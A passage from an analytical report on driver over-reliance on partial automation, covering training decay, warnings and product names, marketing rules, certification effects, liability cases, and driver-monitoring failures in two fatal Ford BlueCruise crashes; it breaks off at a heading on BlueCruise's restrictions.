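A driver can reason quite correctly and still end up here. Suppose a course persuades someone to expect one serious mistake every 1,000 miles, and they give this lesson as much weight as 1,000 miles of their own driving. After 10,000 miles without a mistake, a standard statistical update puts the rate at

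1 / (1,000 + 10,000),

or one mistake every 11,000 miles. The estimate may be accurate for the roads in question. But those miles contain little information about a car stopped in the lane at night, which is what both Ford drivers met. A course that gives only an overall failure rate will soon lose out to experience. One that teaches which situations the system can't handle should last longer, because uneventful miles elsewhere don't contradict it.

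### What does passing a quiz prove?

Drivers in the Netherlands must complete a tutorial and a quiz before using Tesla's system for the first time, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). This is more than most carmakers require, and it costs very little.

A quiz could help owners who are wrong about the basics, and there seem to be many of them. The NTSB cites an IIHS survey of owners of partially automated cars from three makers. Depending on the maker, 12% to 52% of owners were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Some may have believed that the car could drive itself. Others probably knew the official answer but felt comfortable anyway, so they would pass a quiz.

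The San Antonio driver would probably have passed the quiz too. A correct answer shows that the driver knew a fact that day, not how often they will look up from a screen in their second year of ownership.

The same difficulty affects a broader proposal by Kahn and colleagues in a 2024 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They recommend "qualification standards for user understanding" because users who misunderstand a system contribute to so many accidents. Yet one of their examples is Jon McNeill, the Tesla president who wrote in an email that he had missed his exits while using Autopilot, and added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use". McNeill probably needed training on Autopilot less than almost any other driver.

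A qualification would be more useful if it tested how candidates behave when faults are planted in a simulator session long enough for them to get bored. Employers could require this test of plant operators or radiologists. Requiring it of every car owner would be expensive, and some owners would stop using the system rather than take the test.

### How fast does a pass decay?

Whether checks as frequent as airline pilots' would be enough for people who supervise other systems depends on how quickly the effect of training fades. Suppose an operator catches a share *a* of faults just after training and would catch a share *b* with no training, and that half of the remaining advantage disappears every *h* months. After *t* months the operator catches

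*b* + (*a* − *b*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Bahner and colleagues provide rough values for the first two numbers. Students who had seen missed alarms caught 82% of the first faults that the aid missed, and the others caught 20%. If an authority wants operators to catch at least 60%, it has to retrain them after

*t* = *h* × log₂(62/40) ≈ 0.63*h*.

If the effect of training has a half-life of six months, people need a refresher about every four months. If the half-life is two weeks, they need one every nine days, which no employer would accept. A check every six months is enough only if the half-life is at least nine and a half months. The effect may decay along a different curve, but any rule about how long a certificate lasts assumes some rate of decay, and an experiment that trains and tests people on the same day can't measure that rate.

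Measuring how quickly the effect of training fades would not be difficult. Researchers could train several hundred people together, then plant a fault for a different subset of them after a week, three months and a year. Each person could be tested only once, because catching or missing a fault would refresh their training.

Another advantage of recurrent checks is that they can work even if the training doesn't. An airline that grounds pilots who fail has safer pilots on average, even if none of them learned anything. But the check has to resemble the job, and the rote drills used to certify Patriot crews before 2003 didn't.

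### Retraining after an update

Software can change faster than any of these schedules. The Next Web reported that RDW approved version 2026.3.6 of Tesla's system. The day before the approval, Elon Musk announced that a forthcoming version would use a model with ten times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as its predecessor. A driver who passed the quiz in April could later be supervising software that makes different mistakes.

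It would make sense to retrain operators only when an update changes the mistakes they have to catch, since many updates change nothing that the driver has to watch for. If an update lets the car handle roundabouts, drivers need to see how it fails at roundabouts. Participants in Bahner's experiment learned narrow lessons, which suggests that seeing the car fail on a motorway would not be enough. The maker is best placed to say what has changed, and an approval authority could require it to do so.

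Carmakers can fairly object that compulsory lessons would delay safety fixes, or lead drivers to put off installing them. They could avoid this by installing the fix immediately and locking only the new functions until the driver has done a short exercise. The same approach would suit people who change cars. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable system transferred their trust to potentially less capable ones. A qualification for one system should therefore not automatically cover the next, just as a pilot's type rating doesn't automatically cover other types of aircraft.

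An update that only makes failures rarer gives drivers nothing new to learn, but it can still make them less watchful. To check whether drivers are still as alert, the maker could test a sample of them in a simulator a few months after the update, using the same faults as before, and schedule refresher training earlier if they miss more of them.

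## Do warnings, product names and liability change behaviour?

Few car owners take a course on using these systems. They form an idea of what a system can do from its name and advertising before they buy the car, from the manual when they collect it, and from on-screen notices when they drive. An official approval or a certification label may have reassured them before any of that. Legal responsibility is usually decided after a crash, so it can change behaviour only if people anticipate it.

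### Manuals and on-screen notices

Both Ford drivers hit stationary vehicles, which some partial automation has trouble detecting. According to Fortune (2026), Michael Graham, an NTSB board member, objects that carmakers explain this limitation only in the owner's manual, which many people never read in full, and that the caveats there don't match the advertisements. Ford replies that it doesn't present the car as fully autonomous and that the system checks whether drivers are watching the road.

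In its report on the two crashes, the NTSB refers to the "limited effectiveness of directives and warnings" and prefers designs that keep the driver involved. It gives two examples of how far drivers depart from their instructions. In a recent study of everyday driving, people using systems that required hands on the wheel got a first warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 mph. On the trip that ended in the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the system was on for 37 minutes and detected force from the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

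Warnings may still change some drivers' behaviour, even though many drivers don't do what the manual tells them. Crash investigators only meet the drivers for whom a warning failed, so they don't see those who read it and put their phone away.

There is still a simple reason to expect little from a notice that never changes. Once the notice has appeared, the odds that an output is wrong are

[P(wrong) / P(right)] × [P(notice | wrong) / P(notice | right)].

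If the notice appears with every output, the second fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Such a notice can correct a mistaken belief the first time someone reads it, but after that it carries no information. Suppose instead that 5% of outputs are wrong, and that the notice appears with 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. An output with the notice then has a 39% chance of being wrong, so it is well worth checking. About 2% of the outputs without a notice are also wrong, and the user may stop checking those. However, a system that can detect its own errors this well could often avoid making them.

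The CRIDIT chatbot keeps running scores for the user's trust and its own trustworthiness. When it flagged over-trust, it displayed a generic warning, "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." In a small test, Ding and colleagues found that this warning alone did not change the user's estimated trust on 21 of 26 over-trust steps.

That is 81%, but it comes from a study of only 15 people, several of whom must have contributed more than one step. Even if all 26 steps were independent, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The warning was also never withheld at random, so the closest comparison is with the 29 steps where no warning appeared because trust and trustworthiness already matched. Trust stayed the same on 19 of those (66%). The trust score depends mostly on whether the user accepts the answer, so it seldom changes, whatever is on the screen.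 The result is therefore only weak evidence that generic warnings do very little.

Users reacted when the model's answer changed. On steps where the chatbot also received a prompt to correct or explain itself, estimated trust changed 19 times out of 21. It rose in 14 of those cases, so more explanation is not a dependable way to make people more careful.

A specific warning may work better than a general one. Ventura and colleagues gave five groups different introductions to their skin-lesion AI. They told one group that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's answer a lot. Only this introduction reliably affected trust calibration, and only in people's ratings of individual cases. Which 15 cases a person saw explained much more of the variation than any introduction did.

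### How much is in a name?

In 2021, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed 604 American owners who regularly used one of three partial driving automation systems (*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, 2024).

| | GM Super Cruise | Tesla Autopilot | Nissan ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting it drive without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
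| Think texting is safe with the system on (off) | 60% (2%) | 32% (3%) | 14% (2%) |
| Text at least sometimes with the system on (off) | 49% (14%) | 44% (18%) | 19% (10%) |

(The NTSB gives the first figure as 52%.)

Product names are probably not the main influence on how much owners trust these systems. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), the institute's own account of a survey of owners, argues that "Autopilot" makes Tesla's system sound more capable than it is, while "ProPILOT Assist" sounds like an aid. But the most trusting owners had Super Cruise, which sounds like a better sort of cruise control, rather than Autopilot.

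The survey can't isolate the effect of the name because the brands differ in too many other ways. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its television commercials showed them clapping along to a song. ProPILOT Assist stays on while the driver steers within the lane, so the driver still does part of the work. The Super Cruise owners were also older, with about 61% aged 55 or over, against 31% of the Autopilot owners. Interviewers surveyed 90% of the Super Cruise owners by phone, while two-thirds of the Autopilot owners filled in an online form, and people may admit different things to an interviewer than on a form.

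The ranking also depends on the road. Most of the owners who felt comfortable not watching were thinking of free-flowing motorway traffic. Combining the survey's figures gives about 21% of all Autopilot users who would let the car drive itself on major roads with traffic lights, compared with 7% of Super Cruise users and 4% of ProPILOT Assist users. Autopilot users are by far the most trusting on that measure, though this may partly reflect where each system can be switched on.

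Mueller and colleagues wanted regular users, so their survey doesn't cover people who trust these systems too little. They turned away 256 people who never or almost never used the system in their car, a large number compared with the final sample of 604. Frightening warnings could discourage even more people from using these systems.

A cleaner test is to give people only the name. Eric Teoh, another researcher at the institute, did this with about 2,000 drivers in *What's in a Name?* (2020). He found that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of four other names. This is decent evidence that a name affects first impressions, although many respondents had probably heard of Tesla's system. The survey can't show whether the name still matters after a year of driving.

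Tesla changed its product's name in Europe this autumn, but it also cut the speed margin at about the same time, so either could explain any change in driving. A carmaker could test the effect of names much better by randomly showing new owners one of two names on the screen for the same software, then comparing how often each group ignores prompts.

### Marketing rules in California, Britain and China

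In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative judge agreed and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to change its wording. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licences. Tesla has sued to overturn the finding.

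The case changed the marketing, but not until more than three years after the accusation and about a decade after Tesla introduced the name Autopilot. Owners who bought their cars during that decade had already formed their own views of what Autopilot can do.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to prevent confusion before the sale by creating two marketing offences. The first is using restricted terms, which ministers will list, to market a vehicle that the government hasn't authorised as self-driving. The second is marketing such a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse users about whether it can safely and legally drive itself. This should cover an advertisement that uses none of the listed terms but shows a driver asleep. The government consulted on the terms in 2025 and said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, so British drivers don't yet have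 this protection.

China moved fastest. In April 2025, the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what driver assistance can do and barred terms like "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" from advertisements for it. Weeks earlier, three people had died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance until moments before the crash. In September 2025, the ministry issued a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, which it intended to apply from 2027.

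None of these measures came with data on how drivers behaved before and after. They are still easy to justify as consumer protection, because people pay thousands of dollars for these features. American buyers are suing Tesla on that basis. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla wants an appeals court to break up the class action, arguing that there is no proof every member saw the disputed statement on its website. If Tesla is right, that is a reason to regulate names before advertisements, because almost every owner must have seen the name even if some missed a given web page.

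### When approval itself feeds over-trust

Users can also take reassurance from a regulator's approval. Mueller and colleagues mention a common misconception that American regulators have vetted the partial automation now on sale. In Europe an authority has vetted it, so drivers there have a better reason to feel reassured.

Experiments with certified AI suggest that reassurance can make people less watchful. The most relevant figures come from a summary of the academic study *Certified But Imperfect* by the vendor OwnYourAI. The study had 644 people work online with an AI that identified bacterial infestations, and varied whether the AI was certified and how reliable it was. Before using it, people rated their trust in the certified AI at 3.53, compared with 3.19 for the uncertified one. Their vigilance was 3.67 with the certified AI and 3.87 with the uncertified one.

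These differences were small and faded with use. After that, trust and vigilance depended mainly on how well the AI had performed. An AI that performed badly fell further short of people's expectations if it was certified, and this lowered their trust in it.

This finding is less reassuring for certified systems on the road. People in the experiment could correct their first impression because the AI was unreliable and soon made obvious mistakes. A certified system may go months without one, and by then its users will have become complacent for other reasons.

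OwnYourAI also concludes that certification improved appropriate reliance, because people with an unreliable AI followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. But this measure, relative AI reliance, covers only cases in which the AI was right, so it would also improve if a label made people accept all of the AI's advice.

Other studies have had mixed results on how much labels matter. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found that labels significantly raised trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. *Beyond Black Boxes*, a more recent paper, states in its subtitle that AI certification labels increase adoption through trust. By contrast, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference, except that people trusted the AI more if they trusted the institution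 behind the seal. People probably trust a national vehicle or medicines authority more than they trust most issuers, so its approval may have a larger effect than an unfamiliar logo.

A certification label that makes operators less watchful cancels some of the safety that certification adds. If the label raised the share of errors that operators miss from 10% to 15%, the certified system would need to make a third fewer dangerous errors to be as safe as an uncertified one. Good certification could easily achieve that, and a label also prevents harm when it leads people to use a system that performs better than they do.

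The same effect can distort the tests that come before approval. Participants in a trial know that the system hasn't been approved, and may watch it more closely than customers will. An authority could check for this by telling a random half of the participants that the system has approval, and explaining the deception afterwards. It could also make the approval notice more specific. RDW's case for Tesla's system depends on the driver watching the road, but a buyer who hears only that the Dutch government approved the car won't know this.

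### Who answers for a crash?

Under American product-liability law, a maker can be liable if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, including the risk from foreseeable misuse. A warning generally doesn't excuse a maker that could reasonably have designed the danger out. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, is similar. Its recitals give a user's lapse of concentration as an example of foreseeable behaviour and state that warnings alone can't make a defective product safe.

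Foreseeability is not hard to show for partial automation. If a maker's cars remind drivers every few miles to put their hands back on the wheel, the maker can hardly claim that it did not expect drivers to take their hands off.

A jury considered this argument in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

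Tesla appealed, and on 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, and asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as they say Florida law requires. A bill to restrict punitive damages against makers of driver-assistance systems failed in a Florida Senate committee in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

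How large should the damages be? One standard answer starts from the fact that many victims never sue, or sue and lose. If victims recover in only a share *r* of cases, a maker faces the full cost of the harm only if it pays 1/*r* times the harm when it does lose. Tesla's third came to $43 million, so the jury put the whole harm at about $130 million. The full award of $243 million is 1.9 times that, which would be about right if just over half of comparable victims recovered. With the cap, Tesla would pay about $172 million, which would be right if three-quarters did. Nobody knows the real share, but given how many crashes go unreported, three-quarters looks optimistic. (The calculation also assumes that Tesla should face the cost of the whole harm, including the part the jury blamed on McGee.)

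Liability is unlikely to change drivers' behaviour much, because someone who thinks the car will stop doesn't expect a crash and so has no reason to fear paying for one. It can influence manufacturers, who see the figures for a whole fleet, but it works slowly. More than six years passed between this crash and the verdict, and Tesla changed its software many times in that period.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that responsibility for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest human, such as a driver, even one who had little control over the system. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker. One of her cases is Air France 447, where much of the public blame fell on the pilots.

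The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car followed the same pattern. An Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

She had been looking at a screen, though, and makers can reasonably argue that they told drivers to stay attentive and some chose not to. Tesla said McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, while he searched for his phone. Many people drive the same car without doing that. If makers have to pay whenever someone ignores a clear instruction, they may withdraw systems that help careful drivers, or restrict them until nobody wants to use them.

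The reply is strongest for a case like the Philadelphia crash, where the driver was drunk. It is weaker for drivers whose minds wander. The NTSB distinguishes intentional misuse, such as texting, from mind-wandering, which typically happens because there is too little to attend to. Drivers don't choose to let their minds wander, and telling them to concentrate doesn't enable them to do it for hours. Even when misuse is intentional, the driver can be at fault and the design can also be defective. The Miami jury took that view when it put two-thirds of the blame on McGee and the rest on Tesla.

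## Does monitoring the operator's attention work?

Telling drivers to concentrate may not make them do it, but a car can check whether they seem to be concentrating and sound an alert when they don't. RDW's case for Tesla's system relies heavily on such checks. But sensors can only measure what a driver's hands, eyes and head are doing, so the car has to infer attention from those.

### What the sensors can detect

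Older systems measure torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects none for a set time, the car issues a hands-off warning. But a hand resting on the wheel may produce no torque, so drivers who are holding it can get the warning too. A knee or a weight hung on the rim does produce torque, so drivers can avoid the warning with their hands off the wheel.

Newer systems point a camera at the driver's face. Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, has one on top of the steering column. Software estimates where the driver is looking and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instruments or the central screen. The driver counts as attentive only when looking at the windshield. If the driver looks elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the car shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the chime comes three seconds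 after the warning. If the driver still doesn't look back at the road, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes to about 6 mph or a complete stop.

Neither method can detect when a driver's mind wanders while they are looking ahead. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no car on the market can detect what a driver is thinking. A camera also cannot detect over-trust. The NTSB cites research in which drivers saw a hazard coming and expected the car to deal with it, and a camera would register such a driver as attentive until the moment of impact.

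### Two crashes in eight days

Both fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024 involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E that hit a stationary car at night. Neither the driver nor the Mach-E braked or steered away in either crash.

On 24 February, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford through San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph, 5 mph over the limit, following navigation directions to a charging station. He hit the back of a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing its driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another motorist had already changed lanes to avoid it.

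On 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford at about 72 mph through roadworks in Philadelphia with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane, and a Hyundai driver had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Hyundai and pushed it into the Toyota, killing both other drivers. The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. At her speed, she could have seen the Hyundai for at most five seconds, compared with almost eight at 45 mph. A car ahead of her had swerved around the obstruction and may have hidden it for part of that time.

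The drivers had less backup than they probably realised. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving, because it might otherwise brake for signs and bridges. The owner's manual does not mention this. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars, but Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect such systems to recognise a stationary car confidently at that speed in the dark. The driver was therefore the only dependable safeguard, and the camera was meant to keep the driver watching the road.

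Ford replied that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor in the crashes, according to CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* (2026). This is a fair point about Philadelphia, where a drunk driver might have crashed in any car, but it's misleading about San Antonio. Police there saw no sign that the Ford driver was drunk. The driver of the stationary Honda had alcohol in his blood, which may explain why the Honda had stopped but not why the Ford driver failed to see it.

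The claim about defects is also weaker than it sounds, because NHTSA's investigations of BlueCruise were still open in April. The NTSB mostly complained about equipment that had worked as Ford intended.

### The last five seconds in San Antonio

The Ford's monitoring module recorded where the driver looked just before impact. At 74.7 mph, the car covered about 110 feet every second.

| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at | Duration | Distance covered |
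|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s | 153 ft |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 44 ft |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s | 175 ft |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 44 ft |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s | 110 ft |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 22 ft |

He looked away for 4 of the 5 seconds, and the system classed him as attentive. Its timer only counted continuous time away, and any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds set it back to zero. His longest look away was 1.6 seconds, so he never came close to the five-second limit. (He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.)

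Under this rule, a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and then glanced up for 0.2 seconds would spend 96% of the journey (4.9/5.1) looking elsewhere without getting an alert.

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, also counts short looks away from the road. A car that follows its protocol must detect when the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count.

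The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The Ford alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for 5 or 8 seconds (the data don't show which). Adding the final 4 seconds to those two looks gives the NTSB's range. But only the last second of the first look fell within the 30 seconds, so the recorded time away is 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 seconds or 1 + 8 + 4 = 13 seconds, plus any looks the car didn't record.

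That is just enough to reach Euro NCAP's limit. Whether and when a warning would have come depends on whether he ever looked at the road for two full seconds:

- If he never did, the total would have reached 10 seconds between 14 and 8 seconds before impact.
- If he did so only between the two alerts, the count would have restarted. A warning would then have come about 2.6 seconds before impact, or not at all.
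- If he did so after the second alert, he would have built up only 4 seconds by the time he crashed, and there would have been no warning.

So Euro NCAP's rule might not have prevented this crash. The driver got an alert eight seconds before impact, when the Honda was almost 900 feet ahead and already in view. He must have looked up, because the alerts stopped, but within three seconds he was looking at the screen again. A warning that continued until he had watched the road for two seconds might have helped more than an extra warning he could dismiss with a glance.

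Even if he had looked properly, he might have missed the stopped car, since he had no reason to expect one on a quiet motorway. The NTSB cites an experiment in which hazards appeared in only 1% of driving scenes. People were shown each scene briefly and missed 57% of the hazards.

Euro NCAP's rule also has a loophole. As the NTSB describes it, a driver could look away in short bursts for just under 10 seconds, watch the road for two, and start again, spending about four-fifths of the time looking away. This is better than 96%, but a stricter limit on total time looking away would be better.

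### A phone at the top of the wheel

In the Philadelphia crash, the driver-monitoring camera system placed the driver's gaze on the windshield for the last five seconds before impact and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a photograph it saved from two seconds before impact shows her left hand around a dark object with a straight edge.

In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested whether the object could have been a phone that the system had missed. They sat a man in a parked Mach-E, matched his position to the photograph and had him hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking at the windshield, whether he held it upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone there, the system correctly recorded that he was looking at the instruments. The phone probably caused the error because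 it raised the point he was looking at, and the camera, mounted below it, couldn't detect that it blocked his view.

The test used only one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman in the crash. It shows that BlueCruise could register a driver looking at a phone as watching the road, but not that she was reading one. Her phone records show no call or text at the time, but investigators never got access to the phone itself, so they couldn't rule out other apps. A driver who discovered this flaw could have looked at a phone for a whole journey while the car's data recorded them as attentive.

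### What Europe requires and the United States doesn't

| Standard | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU law | Compulsory for new models since 2024 and for all new cars since July 2026 | A system that monitors gaze and warns distracted drivers, whether or not automation is on |
| Euro NCAP | Voluntary, but needed for a top rating | A warning after one look away of more than 3 seconds; repeated short looks; phone use, including a phone held high on the wheel |
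| IIHS | Voluntary rating, introduced in March 2024 | Accuracy of eye and head tracking; a driver holding a phone-shaped object; tricks such as hanging a weight on the wheel |
| US federal law | No requirement | Nothing |

Ratings can push carmakers to improve, but they mostly compare one car with another. IIHS and *Consumer Reports* both rated BlueCruise favourably against its rivals. Its camera was an advance on systems that sensed only steering torque, but it still classified both drivers as attentive.

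The NTSB first asked NHTSA in 2020 to work with SAE International on a standard for driver monitoring. SAE showed little interest. NHTSA has continued its own research and presented some early results in November 2025, but has not proposed a rule.

In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in every new car with partial automation. At a minimum, the monitoring should warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and time alerts to keep eyes-off-road time as short as possible. The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars. These requests are sensible, and the first two address what went wrong in the crashes. But the letters set no numerical thresholds, so NHTSA would have to decide how many seconds of looking away are too many and how often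 a system may misjudge a driver.

A gaze standard wouldn't address drunk driving, either. Ford's camera isn't designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness. Congress gave the transport department until November 2024 to require technology against impaired driving in new cars, but the department missed that deadline. The NTSB has repeated its request for such a rule.

### Do drivers learn to watch the road, or learn the alerts?

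Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people, all new to partial automation, as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot in these cars monitored drivers only through the steering wheel, but the researchers had added their own cameras. The drivers got 3,858 alerts over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the source of the NTSB's figure of one alert every 3.2 miles.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
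| Alerts that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts (the car slows down and disables Autopilot for the rest of the trip) | 9 | 1 |

The alerts clearly changed drivers' behavior. Drivers let far fewer of them escalate, and lockouts almost disappeared. Alerts escalated after drivers had ignored the car for an average of 18 seconds.

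But the drivers weren't paying more attention. In the periods around first-stage alerts, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The shares spent looking somewhere other than the road or the car's screen and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Once an alert ended, drivers who let go of the wheel did so about a second sooner than in week 1. They had learned how long they could ignore the road and what would stop an alert.

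Some drivers continued distracting activities, pausing only for the quick movements that stopped the alerts, according to IIHS's summary of the research, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

It's hard to say whether the alerts did more good than harm, because nobody in the study drove without them. Drivers' attention might have drifted further without alerts. The researchers also looked only at the periods around alerts, not whole journeys, and 12 of the 16 lockouts came from one driver. A carmaker could settle the question by randomly giving cars a three-second or five-second limit, then comparing how late drivers react to real hazards.

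Drivers of other cars show a similar decline in attention. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, studied volunteers who used Volvo's system for four weeks. They paid less attention to the road with partial automation than when driving manually, either from early on or increasingly over the month. One of the three groups was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout, according to CarExpert's *study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*. A month is short compared with how long people own a car, so these studies can't show when the decline stops.

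NBC News identified 43 videos of apparently sleeping Tesla drivers, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy about the videos and asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera covered, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats that interfere with detection.

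The videos can't show how often this happens. Some may be staged, and drivers whom an alert wakes after three seconds don't get filmed. Teslas drive a huge number of miles, so 43 clips could come from a system that nearly always works. But each genuine clip shows a car that kept going with a sleeping driver for at least as long as the clip lasts, which monitoring is supposed to prevent. NHTSA could answer Krishnamoorthi's question about sunglasses with an afternoon of testing.

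### The cost of false alarms

The rate of one warning every 3.2 miles overstates how often drivers broke the hands-on-wheel rule. Mueller and colleagues looked at alerts that stopped at the first stage and found that, where the cameras gave a clear view, drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel in 52% of cases. The sensor had failed to detect it. If the unclear cases were similar, drivers got a warranted warning only about once every six and a half miles.

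The share of alerts that began while the driver had a hand on the wheel fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth. Applying those shares to the first-stage alerts suggests that alerts to drivers who had let go rose from roughly 52 per 1,000 miles to 189, while false alerts fell from roughly 210 to 142. The total rose by only a quarter, so a regulator who saw only the total would miss most of the deterioration.

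New drivers, who mostly kept hold of the wheel, got four false alerts for every correct one. This may have taught them that an alert was a request to nudge the wheel and had little to do with safety, although the study can't show this.

An alert can itself distract drivers. Tesla's first-stage alert was a silent message on the central screen. While it was showing, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% to 56%, because they were looking at the screen. A chime or vibration would avoid some of this distraction.

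Cameras also produce false alarms. BlueCruise counts drivers as attentive only when they look through the windshield, so a driver who spends five seconds watching a lorry merge from the side could get a warning for careful driving. A three-second limit would catch more distracted drivers but also warn more careful ones. Sometimes the camera can't see the driver's eyes. Trained people reviewing the Tesla footage frame by frame couldn't code where the driver was looking in about a third of the first-stage alerts, often because of darkness or sunglasses. A camera built for the job should do better, but its designers still have to decide what the car does when the eyes aren't visible. If it warns the driver, people who wear sunglasses will get constant alerts, but if it doesn't, drivers can disable the monitoring by putting on sunglasses.

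Carmakers can reasonably argue against making alerts as strict as possible, because drivers who get too many may stop using a system that helps them or look for ways to defeat it. As with operators' own errors, a regulator would need to limit both how often the monitoring system misses distracted drivers and how often it alerts attentive ones.

### Who gets to see the driver?

Monitoring keeps a camera on the driver's face for hours, and the records can be sent outside the car. One of Ford's programmes collects the car's location and speed every second on roads approved for hands-free driving. Another reports, from a random selection of cars, when the driver's eyes leave the road and when the system issues an alert. But the photograph from Philadelphia stayed in the car until investigators removed the module, and they needed Ford's help to read it.

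Ford requires consent to data sharing before anyone first activates BlueCruise. Owners can later stop sharing data and keep the feature, according to the NTSB. This is decent for owners but doesn't necessarily protect other people who drive the car. The Philadelphia car was registered to someone with the same surname as the driver, so the driver herself may never have agreed to share data.

Safety investigators want cars to record more. Much of this can be done while protecting drivers' privacy, because most of the useful information isn't in the images. The car can work out on board where the driver is looking, discard the images, and keep the number of alerts, the response times and the seconds spent looking away. Those figures, grouped by drivers' experience, would be enough to answer ETSC's question about months of use. Crash investigators need more detail, but only for the half-minute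 or so before an impact. Without the Philadelphia photograph, there would have been little reason to doubt the car's record that its driver was watching the road.

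## When should the system's autonomy be limited?

Limiting a system's autonomy changes the automation so that a lapse of attention does less harm or happens less often, whereas driver monitoring only tries to correct the person. Makers and regulators can choose from six kinds of limit.

| Limit | How it acts on over-reliance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where and how fast the system may run | Avoids situations it handles badly and gives the operator more time | Operators may relax more where it does run |
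| Safeguards that stay on | Catch some of what the operator misses | May fail in the same conditions as the operator |
| Lockout after repeated inattention | Makes inattention costly | Works only if the sensors detect the inattention |
| Designs that keep the person acting | Leave less room to drift off | Less convenient |
| Staged release | Withholds independence until there is evidence | Reviewers can over-rely too |
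| Refusing designs that need constant vigilance | Removes a job that people do badly | Gives up whatever benefit the design had |

### What BlueCruise restricts

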